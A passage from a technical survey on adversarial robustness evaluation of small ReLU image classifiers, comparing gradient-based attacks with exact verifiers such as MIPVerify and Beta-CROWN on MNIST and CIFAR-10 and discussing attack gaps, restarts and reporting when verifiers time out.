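which weights each gap by the distance that the attack found. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.02 and 0.20 where the exact values are 0.01 and 0.19. The gaps are 50% and 5%, so the mean gap is 27.5%. The averages are 0.11 and 0.10, which differ by only 9.1%.

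When the mean gap per case is larger than the gap computed from the average distances, the attack tends to do worst, in relative terms, where its distances are short. The mean gap per case is clearly larger for the adversarially trained network in the ℓ1 norm, at 6.3% compared with 1.2%. For the normal network in the ℓ∞ norm, the two methods give 9.5% and 11.6%, but the published averages have only two significant digits, so rounding alone could account for the difference.

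Papers also differ in whether they express the gap as a fraction of the attack's distance or of the exact distance. The gaps above appear to use the attack's distance, while the studies below use the exact distance. If the exact distance is 11.6% shorter than the attack's, the attack's distance is about 13% longer than the exact one, and Carlini and colleagues do give a range of 6.6% to 13% in their conclusion.

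### An attack that solves one linear region at a time

Bastani and colleagues looked for adversarial examples only in the linear region around the original image, where the on/off pattern of the ReLUs stays the same. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, extended the search to many regions. Their attack works as follows:

1. Take an adversarial example from DeepFool, a fast attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary between classes.
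2. Pick random points around the best examples found so far.
3. For each point, identify its linear region and solve for the nearest adversarial example inside it. With the ℓ2 norm, this is a convex quadratic program.
4. Keep any improvement and repeat, gradually shrinking the area from which the points are drawn.

With the published settings, the method examines at most about 1,500 regions per image. Croce and Hein call it gradient-free in the sense that it doesn't follow the gradient of a loss.

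They compared it with exact ℓ2 distances on two MNIST networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units and the other with hidden layers of 50 and 15 units. They computed the exact distances with their own implementation of the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues. The table gives the ratio d/ρ over the first 50 test images. L-BFGS is the attack from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

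| Attack | One hidden layer, mean | One hidden layer, worst | Two hidden layers, mean | Two hidden layers, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein's | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |

The new attack found the exact optimum for all 50 images on both networks. It took about 2 seconds per image on the first network and less than half a second on the second, while the exact solver needed more than 1,000 seconds. But the sample is small. An attack that missed the optimum on 5% of images would still have about an 8% chance of finding it for all 50.

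The other attacks show the same pattern Carlini and colleagues saw. Croce and Hein plotted each image's ratio for the two best results from these attacks, Carlini-Wagner on the first network and L-BFGS on the second. In both, about 70% of images had a ratio close to 1, and the remaining 30% accounted for nearly all of the error. The ranking of the attacks also changed between networks, although both were tiny and trained on the same task. L-BFGS was the worst of the four on the first network and second best on the other.

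Croce and Hein's attack can also get stuck. Suppose it starts from the adversarial example at −4 in the one-input network. It samples points up to 4 away from there, so it never samples to the right of the original input at 0 and misses the errors just beyond 2. Their later version reduces this risk by starting from several examples in different classes.

### A pool of attacks on 18 networks

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison in the ℓ∞ norm, with 2,241 test images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways: normally, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with an added term that encourages stable ReLUs. The nine resulting networks per dataset had roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. The normally trained networks classified 90% to 96% of the MNIST images correctly, but only 48% to 56% of the CIFAR-10 images,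 far below what larger networks achieve.

Marro and Lombardi attacked every image with seven methods and kept the closest adversarial example that any of them found. The methods were PGD, the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD), Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, a one-step gradient attack, uniform random noise, and the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original. They then used MIPVerify to compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. They left out images for which it did not reach a proven optimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10.

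The pool's mean distance was 4.09% above the exact mean on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10, averaged over the nine networks. These percentages compare averages, so larger relative errors on the least robust images would barely affect them. Of the pool's distances, 80% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 were within 1/255 (the smallest step in an 8-bit image) of the exact value.

The overshoot varied widely between networks. It was 0.26% for one CIFAR-10 network trained for stable ReLUs and 8.76% for one adversarially trained MNIST network, where only 49% of the distances were within 1/255. In all six architectures, the pool overshot more on the adversarially trained network than on the normally trained one:

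| Architecture | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.51% | 2.48% |
| MNIST B | 3.38% | 4.34% |
| MNIST C | 4.52% | 8.76% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.62% | 4.42% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.44% | 3.17% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.11% | 3.10% |

If a researcher measures the benefit of adversarial training with attacks alone, part of the apparent gain comes from the attacks doing worse on the defended network. Here that part is small, at most about 4 percentage points.

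Extra computation did little to make the attacks more accurate. Marro and Lombardi spent about three months tuning the attacks by hand, then derived a faster set of parameters that ran in about eight hours on a single desktop computer. The faster pool overshot the exact distance by 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the slower pool on one dataset and slightly better on the other. The main experiment, with the exact solver and the slower attacks, took about 45,000 core-hours.

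### Predictable and erratic errors

Marro and Lombardi argue that an attack's errors need to be predictable more than they need to be small. They point out that an attack that always overestimates the distance by 10% is as useful for measuring it as an exact method, because dividing its result by 1.1 gives the exact distance. But if an attack returns 0.066 for two images whose exact distances are 0.06 and 0.02, no formula can recover both distances from that result.

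They measured predictability with R², the share of the variation in one distance that a straight line fitted to the other accounts for. For the full pool it averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. The individual attacks, with the slower parameters, did much worse:

| Attack | MNIST overshoot | MNIST R² | CIFAR-10 overshoot | CIFAR-10 R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 4.1% | 0.992 | 2.2% | 0.997 |
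| PGD | 11.0% | 0.975 | 19.4% | 0.952 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 0.910 | 10.7% | 0.926 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 0.812 | 509% | 0.174 |
| One-step gradient | 44.4% | 0.761 | 31.8% | 0.847 |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 0.623 | 1,207% | 0.910 |

Attacks that find closer adversarial examples do not always predict the exact distance better. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise found examples that were on average 13 times as far away as the nearest ones, yet a linear fit to its distances estimates the exact distances fairly well. The Brendel-Bethge attack overshot by less than half as much, but its distances contain almost no information about the exact ones.

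An erratic attack can still improve a pool, because the pool keeps only the shortest distance found for each image. Removing Brendel-Bethge raised the overshoot on MNIST from 4.09% to 6.76%, the largest increase from removing any single attack. Removing either uniform noise or the one-step attack changed nothing. A pool of three attacks (Brendel-Bethge, Carlini-Wagner and PGD) overshot by 4.71%.

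The typical error left after fitting the line is √(1 − R²) times the spread of the distances, so even an R² of 0.992 leaves an error of about 9% of that spread. Marro and Lombardi therefore also fitted lines meant to lie above a chosen share of the exact distances, and tested them on held-out images. The cautious line is meant to overestimate the exact distance for only 1% of images. With the slower attacks, it did so for an average of 0.9% to 1.2% of held-out images on every network. The line meant to overestimate the distance for 99% of images did so for only 90% on one adversarially trained MNIST network.

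The cautious line is a practical tool, but it gives a statistical estimate and cannot guarantee anything about a single image. Fitting it also requires exact distances for some images on the same network, or on one that behaves similarly. A correction of 0.26%, fitted to one of the 18 networks, would be far too small for another that needed 8.76%.

The effect of an overshoot on robust accuracy depends on the radius. An attack misjudges an image at radius ε only if the exact distance ρ is at most ε and the distance d found by the attack is greater than ε. At a radius of 0.1, an attack that always overshoots by 10% misjudges the images with exact distances between 0.091 and 0.1. If many images fall in that range, a small error in distance causes a large error in robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues measured these misses directly for PGD at fixed radii.

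Marro and Lombardi published the adversarial examples from both MIPVerify and the attacks as a dataset called UG100. Researchers can run a new attack on the same networks and images and measure how far its results are from the optimum, without repeating the exact computation. The dataset covers only one norm and 18 small networks, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how an attack would perform in other settings.

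### Benchmarks that use the best attack as the reference

There are no exact distances to compare with for networks of ordinary size. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with the same limit on queries to the model for every attack. Its reference for each image is the shortest distance any attack found.

They score an attack by its curve of accuracy against radius. Let A be the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the curve for the reference distances, ρ₀ the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the radius at which the reference accuracy reaches zero. The score, which they call optimality, is

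(ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 1 if it matches the reference on every image, and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀. For example, if two correctly classified images have reference distances of 1 and 3, then ε₀ = 3 and A* = 2. An attack that finds distances of 1.5 and 3 has A = 2.25 and scores 0.75. If the exact distances were 0.5 and 3, the same attack would score 0.6 against them, and the reference would score 0.8 instead of 1.

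The benchmark therefore ranks attacks against one another, and a score of 1 doesn't mean that an attack is optimal. When someone adds a better attack, the reference distances shrink and the existing scores change, whereas exact distances would stay the same.

Cinà and colleagues also found five errors in the code of some of the attacks, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. These findings are a reason for caution about the figures above, since a result for "the Carlini-Wagner attack" applies to one implementation with one set of parameters.

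### Larger networks and misleading gradients

On small networks, a well-chosen pool of attacks overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a few percent on average. A single attack often overestimates it by 10% to 20%, and sometimes by much more on individual images. Several results suggest that these figures may not hold for other networks.

Croce and Hein's attack found the optimum for every image on the two tiny networks. They then tested it on networks with 1,024 to 10,240 hidden units, where they could compare it only with other attacks. It still beat Carlini-Wagner on average in 16 of 18 configurations, by 1.3% to 9.0%. But on an adversarially trained MNIST network with a single layer of 1,024 units, Carlini-Wagner's distance was at least 5% shorter on 79 of 1,000 images, and in the worst case less than half as long. On a network with ten such layers, it was 27%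 as long in the worst case, so Croce and Hein's attack had overestimated the distance an attacker needs for that image by a factor of almost four.

Running the attack longer helped only partly. Croce and Hein reran it on the 79 images, each time starting from the previous result. After seven runs it had found a closer adversarial example than Carlini-Wagner on 24 of the images, and the distances were still falling.

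Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) report a more extreme case in the follow-up, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. They rewrote the attack for graphics processors so that it could handle networks with more than 2.8 million units. They had no exact values, but any adversarial example that one attack finds and another misses proves that the second overestimated robustness. The table gives accuracy under attack for 500 MNIST images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, on two networks with the same architecture.

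| Attack | Normally trained | Adversarially trained (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 10.6% | 81.2% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 2.8% | 53.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 iterations | 0.6% | 65.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 0.6% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Croce and colleagues' | 0.2% | 3.2% |

On the normally trained network, most of the attacks give nearly the same results. On the adversarially trained one, the best of the established attacks leaves 53.6% of images apparently robust, but the true figure is at most 3.2%. A researcher who relied on the usual attacks would have badly misjudged this network's ℓ2 robustness. The result doesn't refute its robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations, which it was trained to resist. Running Carlini-Wagner for ten times as many iterations lowered its estimate by less than one percentage point, which could easily have been mistaken for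 convergence.

Network size alone doesn't explain the failure. On the largest network that Croce and colleagues tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2.88 million units, PGD and the new attack agreed to within 3 percentage points at every radius. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both attacks could be missing the same adversarial examples, and there is no exact value to check them against.

Gradients can also fail completely. Take a network with one input, the original image at x = 0, and the margin

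m(x) = 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The margin is flat for all x up to 0.5, so an attack that starts at 0 has a gradient of zero and never moves, which leaves no overshoot to correct. The nearest adversarial example is at 0.6. A complete verifier finds it easily because it considers both states of the ReLU and never uses the slope at x. The defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke had made attacks fail in a similar way, and none of the networks in the comparisons with exact distances used such a defense. Marro and Lombardi warn that their results may not hold for other defended models.

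## Exact robust accuracy over whole test sets

Measuring the error in an attack's estimate of robust accuracy requires a complete verifier to determine whether each test image is robust at the given radius. Tjeng and colleagues reported the first such evaluation, using MIPVerify on an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. MIPVerify found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the 10,000 test images and proved the other 95.62% robust. PGD had given a robust error of 4.11%, so it missed 27 images.

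### The first exact counts

MIPVerify gave complete answers for five networks. Four have the same architecture, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and each was given certified training for the radius used in its test. The fifth has two hidden layers of 200 units and was adversarially trained at radius 0.15. Robust error includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. "Breakable" images are classified correctly but have an adversarial example within the radius. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

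| Network | Radius | Ordinary error | Robust error found by PGD | Exact robust error | Images PGD missed | Share of breakable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 | 11% |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 71 | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 | 18% |
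| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 | 21% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 | 43% |

On the last network, measured robust accuracy is 60.8% under PGD, but the true figure is 51.0%, an attack gap of almost ten percentage points. PGD missed more than two in five of the images that have adversarial examples. In the first row, the gap looks negligible because few images have adversarial examples, but PGD still missed about one in nine of them.

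The gap grows steadily with the radius in the four convolutional rows. But each row is a different network trained for a different radius, so the table can't separate the effect of a larger ball from the effect of the training.

The PGD attack that Tjeng and colleagues used starts from a random point in the ball, but they don't give the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts for these figures. The gaps therefore apply to one unspecified PGD configuration, and a longer run might have narrowed them. MIPVerify found an adversarial example for every image where PGD found one, as an exact verifier should.

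A complete count was feasible because most images were easy to verify. On the first network, the solver resolved more than 95% of images without branching on any ReLU, and the whole test set took about 10 hours on eight processors. These results used the commercial solver Gurobi. With the open-source solver GLPK and the same time limit, nearly 4% of the images on the first network were left undecided, so its robust error was known only to lie between 3.50% and 7.30%.

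On six other networks, even Gurobi ran out of time on some images, but the adversarial examples it found still give a lower bound on the attack gap. On a larger convolutional network trained for radius 0.3, PGD found a robust error of 19.70%, but the true value is at least 24.12%.

### Why PGD misses images near the radius

Tjeng and colleagues explain the misses with basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which gradient steps lead to it. PGD succeeds only if it starts in one of these basins, so its chance of success from one random start equals the fraction of the ball that they cover. When the nearest adversarial example is close to the image, adversarial examples are likely to fill a large part of the ball and to have large basins. They may occupy only a small part of the ball if the nearest one lies just inside the radius.

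In the one-input network from the earlier section, the nearest errors begin just beyond 2. At radius 2.1, the errors fill the range from 2 to 2.1, which is 2.4% of the ball. Descent from any point between 1 and 2.1 moves right and reaches them, so the basin covers 26% of the ball. PGD works as well as it does because a basin can be much larger than the set of errors it leads to.

To test the explanation, Tjeng and colleagues sorted the breakable images for the four convolutional networks by exact minimal distortion into bins 0.01 wide, and ran PGD from a single random start per image. PGD almost always succeeded when the minimal distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distortion approached the radius. At the same minimal distortion, PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger radii, as long as the distortion was well below the radii of both networks being compared.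 This may be because a random start in a larger ball is usually further from the original image, and therefore from adversarial examples near it.

All four networks share an architecture and a training method, so the steepness of the decline may not carry over to others.

If the basins cover a fraction p of the ball, the chance that k independent random starts all fail is

(1 − p)ᵏ

To bring this below 5%, an attacker needs 29 starts if p is 10%, 299 if p is 1%, and about 30,000 if p is 0.01%. Restarts therefore help a great deal with moderately small basins but hardly at all with very small ones.

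Researchers usually check whether an attack has had enough restarts by adding more and seeing whether its success rate still rises. This can mislead when basin sizes vary between images. Suppose half of the breakable images have basins that cover 50% of the ball and the other half have basins that cover 0.01%. One start breaks 25% of all breakable images, 20 starts break 50%, and 500 starts break only 52%. A researcher who stopped at 20 because the curve had flattened would miss half of the breakable images.

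The choice of test radius matters for the same reason. Researchers usually test a network at the radius it was trained for. If training pushes many adversarial examples almost to that radius, PGD is weakest at the radius being tested. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that the smallest distortion that fools it is just below the radius for as many inputs as possible. The network would look robust to PGD at that radius but still be vulnerable.

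Running the attack at a few larger radii takes little compute and helps show which images need a closer check. An image that survives at 0.10 but breaks easily at 0.11 is a good candidate for extra restarts, or for a complete verifier if there is time for only a limited number of queries. It may still be robust at 0.10.

### Faster bounds on graphics processors

MIPVerify relies on a general-purpose solver, which runs on ordinary processors and doesn't use a network's layered structure. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) replaced the linear programs inside branch and bound with a calculation that runs on graphics processors. For each subproblem, it works backwards through the layers to find a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. The smallest value of a linear function over an ε-ball has a simple formula, so the bound requires no solver.

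When the search fixes a ReLU as on, only part of the ball remains relevant, but the simple formula in earlier methods of this kind still minimises over the whole ball. *Beta-CROWN* corrects this by adding a penalty. Suppose the linear bound on the margin is x + 0.5, the ball runs from −2 to 2, and the search has fixed a ReLU as on, which requires x ≥ 1. The smallest value of the bound over the whole ball is −1.5, which is negative and so proves nothing. The penalty is β(1 − x), where β is at least zero. It is zero or negative wherever x ≥ 1, so adding it to the bound still gives a valid lower bound there. With β = 1, the sum is 1.5 everywhere, which is positive, so the subproblem contains no error.

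Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve β with a few gradient steps and stop at any point. It handles many subproblems in parallel. On a benchmark of three small CIFAR-10 networks, with one wrong class to rule out per image and a one-hour limit, it left at most 3% of the queries undecided, compared with 40% to 68% for a verifier based on mixed-integer programming.

*Beta-CROWN* also compares the share of images it could prove robust with accuracy under PGD. The attack gap can't exceed the difference between the two. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, both were 24.8% of 1,000 images, so the exact robust accuracy on those images is 24.8%. On a small convolutional MNIST network, they were 72.7% and 73.2%. The differences were larger on four fully connected MNIST networks, ranging from 12.7 to 20 percentage points. On seven networks from another benchmark, most of them adversarially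 trained, they ranged from 3.5 to 18.5 points. These figures don't show whether the verifier ran out of time on robust images or PGD missed adversarial examples.

### A search through ReLU patterns

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, took on the undecided images from the attacker's side. They first gave conventional attacks far more computation than usual. Two versions of PGD, aimed at several wrong classes, each used 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. The team also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that needs no tuning. A verifier built on *Beta-CROWN*, called α,β-CROWN, then tried to prove the surviving images robust. Whatever remained undecided went to a new attack that searches through on/off patterns of the ReLUs, in four parts:

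1. It collects perturbed images that the network still classifies correctly, but only by a small margin. Most of these near misses come from PGD at first.
2. It fixes eight ReLUs at a time in all 256 combinations and computes a lower bound on the margin for each. A positive bound rules out a combination. It continues with a random selection of the others, favouring those with the lowest bounds.
3. It passes the most promising combinations to a mixed-integer solver. To shrink the problem, it also fixes the ReLUs that are in the same state in all the near misses.
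4. In parallel, it takes individual near misses, frees the ReLUs on which the near misses disagree, and has the solver search among the patterns this allows.

The team applied this procedure to all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks. In the table, the third column of figures shows the number of images whose robustness neither the attacks nor the verifier could determine, and the last column shows how many of those the new attack broke.

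| Network | Training | Radius | Proved robust | Correct under the conventional attacks | Undecided images | Broken by the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | Adversarial | 0.3 | 81.71% | 82.18% | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | Adversarial | 0.3 | 67.46% | 73.62% | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | Adversarial | 2/255 | 47.48% | 48.99% | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | Adversarial | 2/255 | 49.65% | 52.30% | 265 | 1 |
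| CIFAR-10 E | Adversarial | 2/255 | 44.35% | 53.49% | 914 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | Normal | 2/255 | 9.00% | 21.07% | 1,207 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 G | Certified | 2/255 | 50.15% | 50.15% | 0 | – |
| CIFAR-10 H | Certified | 8/255 | 22.43% | 22.44% | 1 | – |

(One of the networks C to E also had a certified-training term in its loss.)

Networks G and H come from the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues, so the earlier and later results can be compared on the same networks and images. For G, MIPVerify had placed the robust error between 49.84% and 50.20%, and PGD had found 48.23%, missing at least 161 images. The later count is exactly 49.85%, and the later conventional attacks missed no images. For H, the original PGD had missed at least 77 images, and the later attacks missed at most one. Better attack algorithms and far more restarts both contributed to the improvement, but the comparison doesn't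 show how much each did.

On the other six networks, the new attack proved that the conventional attacks had overestimated robustness by at least 0.01 to 0.32 percentage points, depending on the network. The exact attack gap is unknown, but it is between 0.20 and 0.47 points on network A and between 0.06 and 9.14 on network E. The new attack broke fewer than 1% of the undecided images on E. Most of them may be robust, or they may have adversarial examples that are too hard for this attack to find as well.

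On network B, a trial with parts of the attack switched off showed that most of the extra adversarial examples came from searching around near misses. Descending through random ReLU patterns broke 4 images, and using the verifier's bounds to choose among patterns broke 6. Adding the search around near misses raised this to 31, and the complete attack broke 32. Restarting PGD from near misses did not help, because PGD or stronger attacks had already optimised them. So many of these images had an adversarial example with a ReLU pattern close to one that PGD had already reached, but following the gradient did not lead to it.

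On network B, the new attack took an average of 167 seconds for each image it broke. A general mixed-integer solver averaged 2,210 seconds per broken image and broke only 20. Zhang and colleagues recommend the new attack for images that faster attacks and verifiers leave undecided. Zhang reports in conference slides titled *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that the attack has since become part of α,β-CROWN.

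### AutoAttack and complete verification in 2026

More recent training methods have produced larger networks that a complete verifier can still handle. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a student network to match the output probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher of the same design, even on adversarial examples. A second term in the student's loss uses interval arithmetic to keep the network easy to verify. They tested both networks with AutoAttack and α,β-CROWN. TinyImageNet, the hardest of the three datasets, contains small photographs in 200 classes.

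| Dataset and radius | Student, proved robust | Student, accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference | Teacher, accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 | 33.16% |

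The count in the first row is exact to within two images. The second row shows how much training has improved since the first exact counts. Robust accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 is now at least 93.98%, compared with exactly 74.21% for the convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues.

The teachers look more robust than the students in four of the five rows, but only the AutoAttack results support this. Melis and colleagues give the teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to establish that, since ten failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time if the verifier could prove a quarter of all images robust. The teachers' true robust accuracy could be close to the AutoAttack figure or far below it.

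The ranking of training methods can depend on whether researchers compare accuracy under attack or verified accuracy. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, an earlier method, CC-DIST, which copies a teacher network's internal features, reached 69.97% under AutoAttack, and the new method reached 68.38%. But the verifier proved only 59.80% of images robust for CC-DIST, compared with 65.20% for the new method. CC-DIST's true robust accuracy could be higher or lower than the new method's, so we can't tell from these results which network is more robust.

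The gap between accuracy under attack and the share of images proved robust widens as training puts less weight on verification. On TinyImageNet, reducing the weight of the interval term steadily raised accuracy under AutoAttack, while the share of images proved robust rose at first and then fell steeply. Exact robust accuracy is often hardest to measure for the networks that do best under attack.

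How far the attack gap has narrowed is therefore known only for certified training. On network G it fell from at least 1.6 percentage points to zero, and on the 2026 students it is at most 3.3 points and sometimes close to zero. For adversarial training, the gap is known to within a fraction of a point on a few small networks, but on most others it could be several points because the verifier leaves too many images undecided. For the same reason, the gap could be as large as 12 points on the one normally trained network in the 2022 comparison.

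### What an exact count covers

A robust error computed exactly for a test set still has sampling error as an estimate for new images from the same source. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin is about 0.4 percentage points for a robust error of 4.38% and about 1 point for one of 48.98%. Some of the *Beta-CROWN* comparisons use only 200 images, where the margin is 6 or 7 points. Sampling error of that size can easily hide a difference between two training methods, even if the verifier determines whether every image is robust.

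The count also applies to only one set of perturbations, and a network that withstands all of them may still fail on a slightly rotated digit. Tjeng and colleagues note that their method isn't limited to norm balls and can handle any flat-sided set of perturbed images, or a union of such sets, which covers some kinds of blurring. They leave open the harder problem of defining a set that contains the images people consider similar to the original.

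The definition of robust accuracy also assumes that every image in the ball has the same correct label as the original. This can't hold if the radius is large enough. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every MNIST image contains the uniformly grey image with all pixels at 0.5. A network can assign that image to only one class, so it fails on every test image from the other nine classes. No network can therefore have a robust accuracy above about 11% at this radius, which is the share of test images that show the most common digit.

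At a radius of 0.4, an attacker can fade white strokes to 0.6 and raise parts of the black background to 0.4. That leaves enough contrast to read many digits, but the attacker can also weaken one stroke while drawing another. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used radii from published work to construct perturbations that provably leave certified networks' predictions unchanged but change the class according to human labellers.

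Suppose an attacker changes an image of a 4 so that people read it as a 9, while staying within the allowed perturbation ball. A network counts as robust on that image if it still classifies it as a 4, and as broken if it classifies it as a 9. A training method can therefore raise exact robust accuracy by making the network ignore changes that people would notice. Checking for this requires people to label perturbed images, including those on which the network's classification stays the same. A verifier is not designed to return those images, because it doesn't count an unchanged classification as a failure.

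## Reporting results when the verifier runs out of time

On most networks, a verifier reaches its time or memory limit on some images. A test image counts as robust if the verifier proves that no adversarial example exists within the radius, broken if the network misclassifies the image or the verifier finds an adversarial example within the radius, and undecided if the verifier stops before settling the question. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that researchers can decide more images by extending the limit.

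### Bounds on robust accuracy

Suppose a test set has N images, of which r are robust, b are broken and u are undecided. Robust accuracy is lowest if every undecided image has an adversarial example, and highest if none does:

r/N ≤ R(ε) ≤ (r + u)/N = 1 − b/N

The width of this interval is u/N, the undecided share.

The widest interval for robust error that Tjeng and colleagues report is for an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units. The network was trained for certified robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, using bounds from semidefinite programming (SDP), a form of convex optimisation. The robust error measured with PGD was 11.51%. MIPVerify showed that 1,436 of the 10,000 test images were not robust, including 418 that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, and proved 6,919 robust. It reached its 1,200-second limit on the other 1,645, so the robust error is between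 14.36% and 30.81%.

Researchers can narrow such an interval by adding results from other tools, because a valid proof or adversarial example counts whichever tool produced it. The researchers who trained this network had also built an incomplete verifier for it. On its own, that verifier gave an upper bound of 34.77% on the robust error, weaker than MIPVerify's 30.81%. But it proved 372 of MIPVerify's 1,645 undecided images robust, which lowers the upper bound to 27.09%.

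The share of undecided images that are robust can vary greatly between networks, so replacing the interval with a single estimate that assumes a fixed share can be badly wrong. MIPVerify left 36 images undecided on a CIFAR-10 network tested at radius 2/255 and 31 on another tested at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues later settled nearly every image on both networks, and their totals imply that only 1 of the 36 images had an adversarial example, compared with 27 or 28 of the 31.

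### The same network with three solvers

The interval also depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues tried the open-source solver Cbc, in addition to Gurobi and GLPK, on the convolutional MNIST network whose exact robust error at radius 0.1 is 4.38%.

| Solver | Robust error | Undecided images | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 0 | 3.5 s |
| Cbc | 4.30% to 4.82% | 52 | 18.9 s |
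| GLPK | 3.50% to 7.30% | 380 | 35.8 s |

The three results are consistent, since the exact value lies inside both intervals. But for the same network, a paper that gave only the share of images proved robust would report 95.62% with Gurobi and 92.70% with GLPK.

Faster methods had already shown that the robust error was between 4.11% and 5.82%, an interval less than half as wide as GLPK's. PGD gave the lower bound by finding adversarial examples, including for at least 61 images that GLPK left undecided, and an incomplete verifier gave the upper bound. It therefore makes sense to run an attack and an incomplete verifier first and use the complete verifier only on the images they leave undecided.

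### Unfinished distance searches

A search for the minimal distortion can also stop early. The exact value is then unknown, but it lies between the largest radius at which the verifier proved robustness and the distance to the closest adversarial example found. Statisticians call such an observation interval-censored. If the search found no adversarial example, only the lower limit is known.

Suppose five images have minimal distortions of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.18. The verifier finishes the first three and leaves intervals of 0.05 to 0.12 and 0.09 to 0.20 for the other two. The mean then depends on how researchers treat the unfinished searches:

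| Treatment | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Exact values, which the researchers don't have | 0.080 |
| Record the closest adversarial example found | 0.088 |
| Drop the unfinished images | 0.040 |
| Record the largest radius proved robust | 0.052 |

**Recording the closest adversarial example.** When Carlini and colleagues averaged over all 90 of their cases, they used the closest adversarial example found for those that Reluplex did not finish. This can overestimate the minimal distortion but never underestimate it. It also makes the attack look better than it is, because if the verifier has found nothing closer than the attack's own example, the recorded gap is zero even though a much closer example may exist.

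Dropping the images that the verifier fails to finish can bias the mean distance in either direction, depending on which images they are. On Carlini and colleagues' normally trained network, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished cases and 0.063 for all 90, so the 52 unfinished cases averaged about 0.078. Dropping them makes the network look less robust than it is, unless the attack did far worse on them than on the finished ones.

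Marro and Lombardi gave MIPVerify up to 7,200 seconds for its main run on each image and dropped the cases it did not finish. On average, they dropped 11.95% of cases on MNIST and 16.30% on CIFAR-10, but the share varied widely between networks. MIPVerify finished every image on three of the CIFAR-10 networks but only 56% on another, so the results for that network leave out almost half of its images.

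Dropping the cases that timed out may also have affected Marro and Lombardi's comparison of attacks with exact distances. They gave MIPVerify the attacks' distances as a starting limit. Where the attacks did badly, the search began with a looser limit and was probably more likely to run out of time. If so, the dropped images include some of the attacks' worst results, and the reported average overshoots are too low.

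When a verifier runs out of time, one option is to record the largest radius it proved robust. The critical ε of Bosman and colleagues is such a radius, so it can only underestimate the minimal distortion. They call the width of the interval containing the minimal distortion the verification gap. This gap was wider than one step of their grid in only 61 of 2,301 searches on 12 normally trained MNIST networks.

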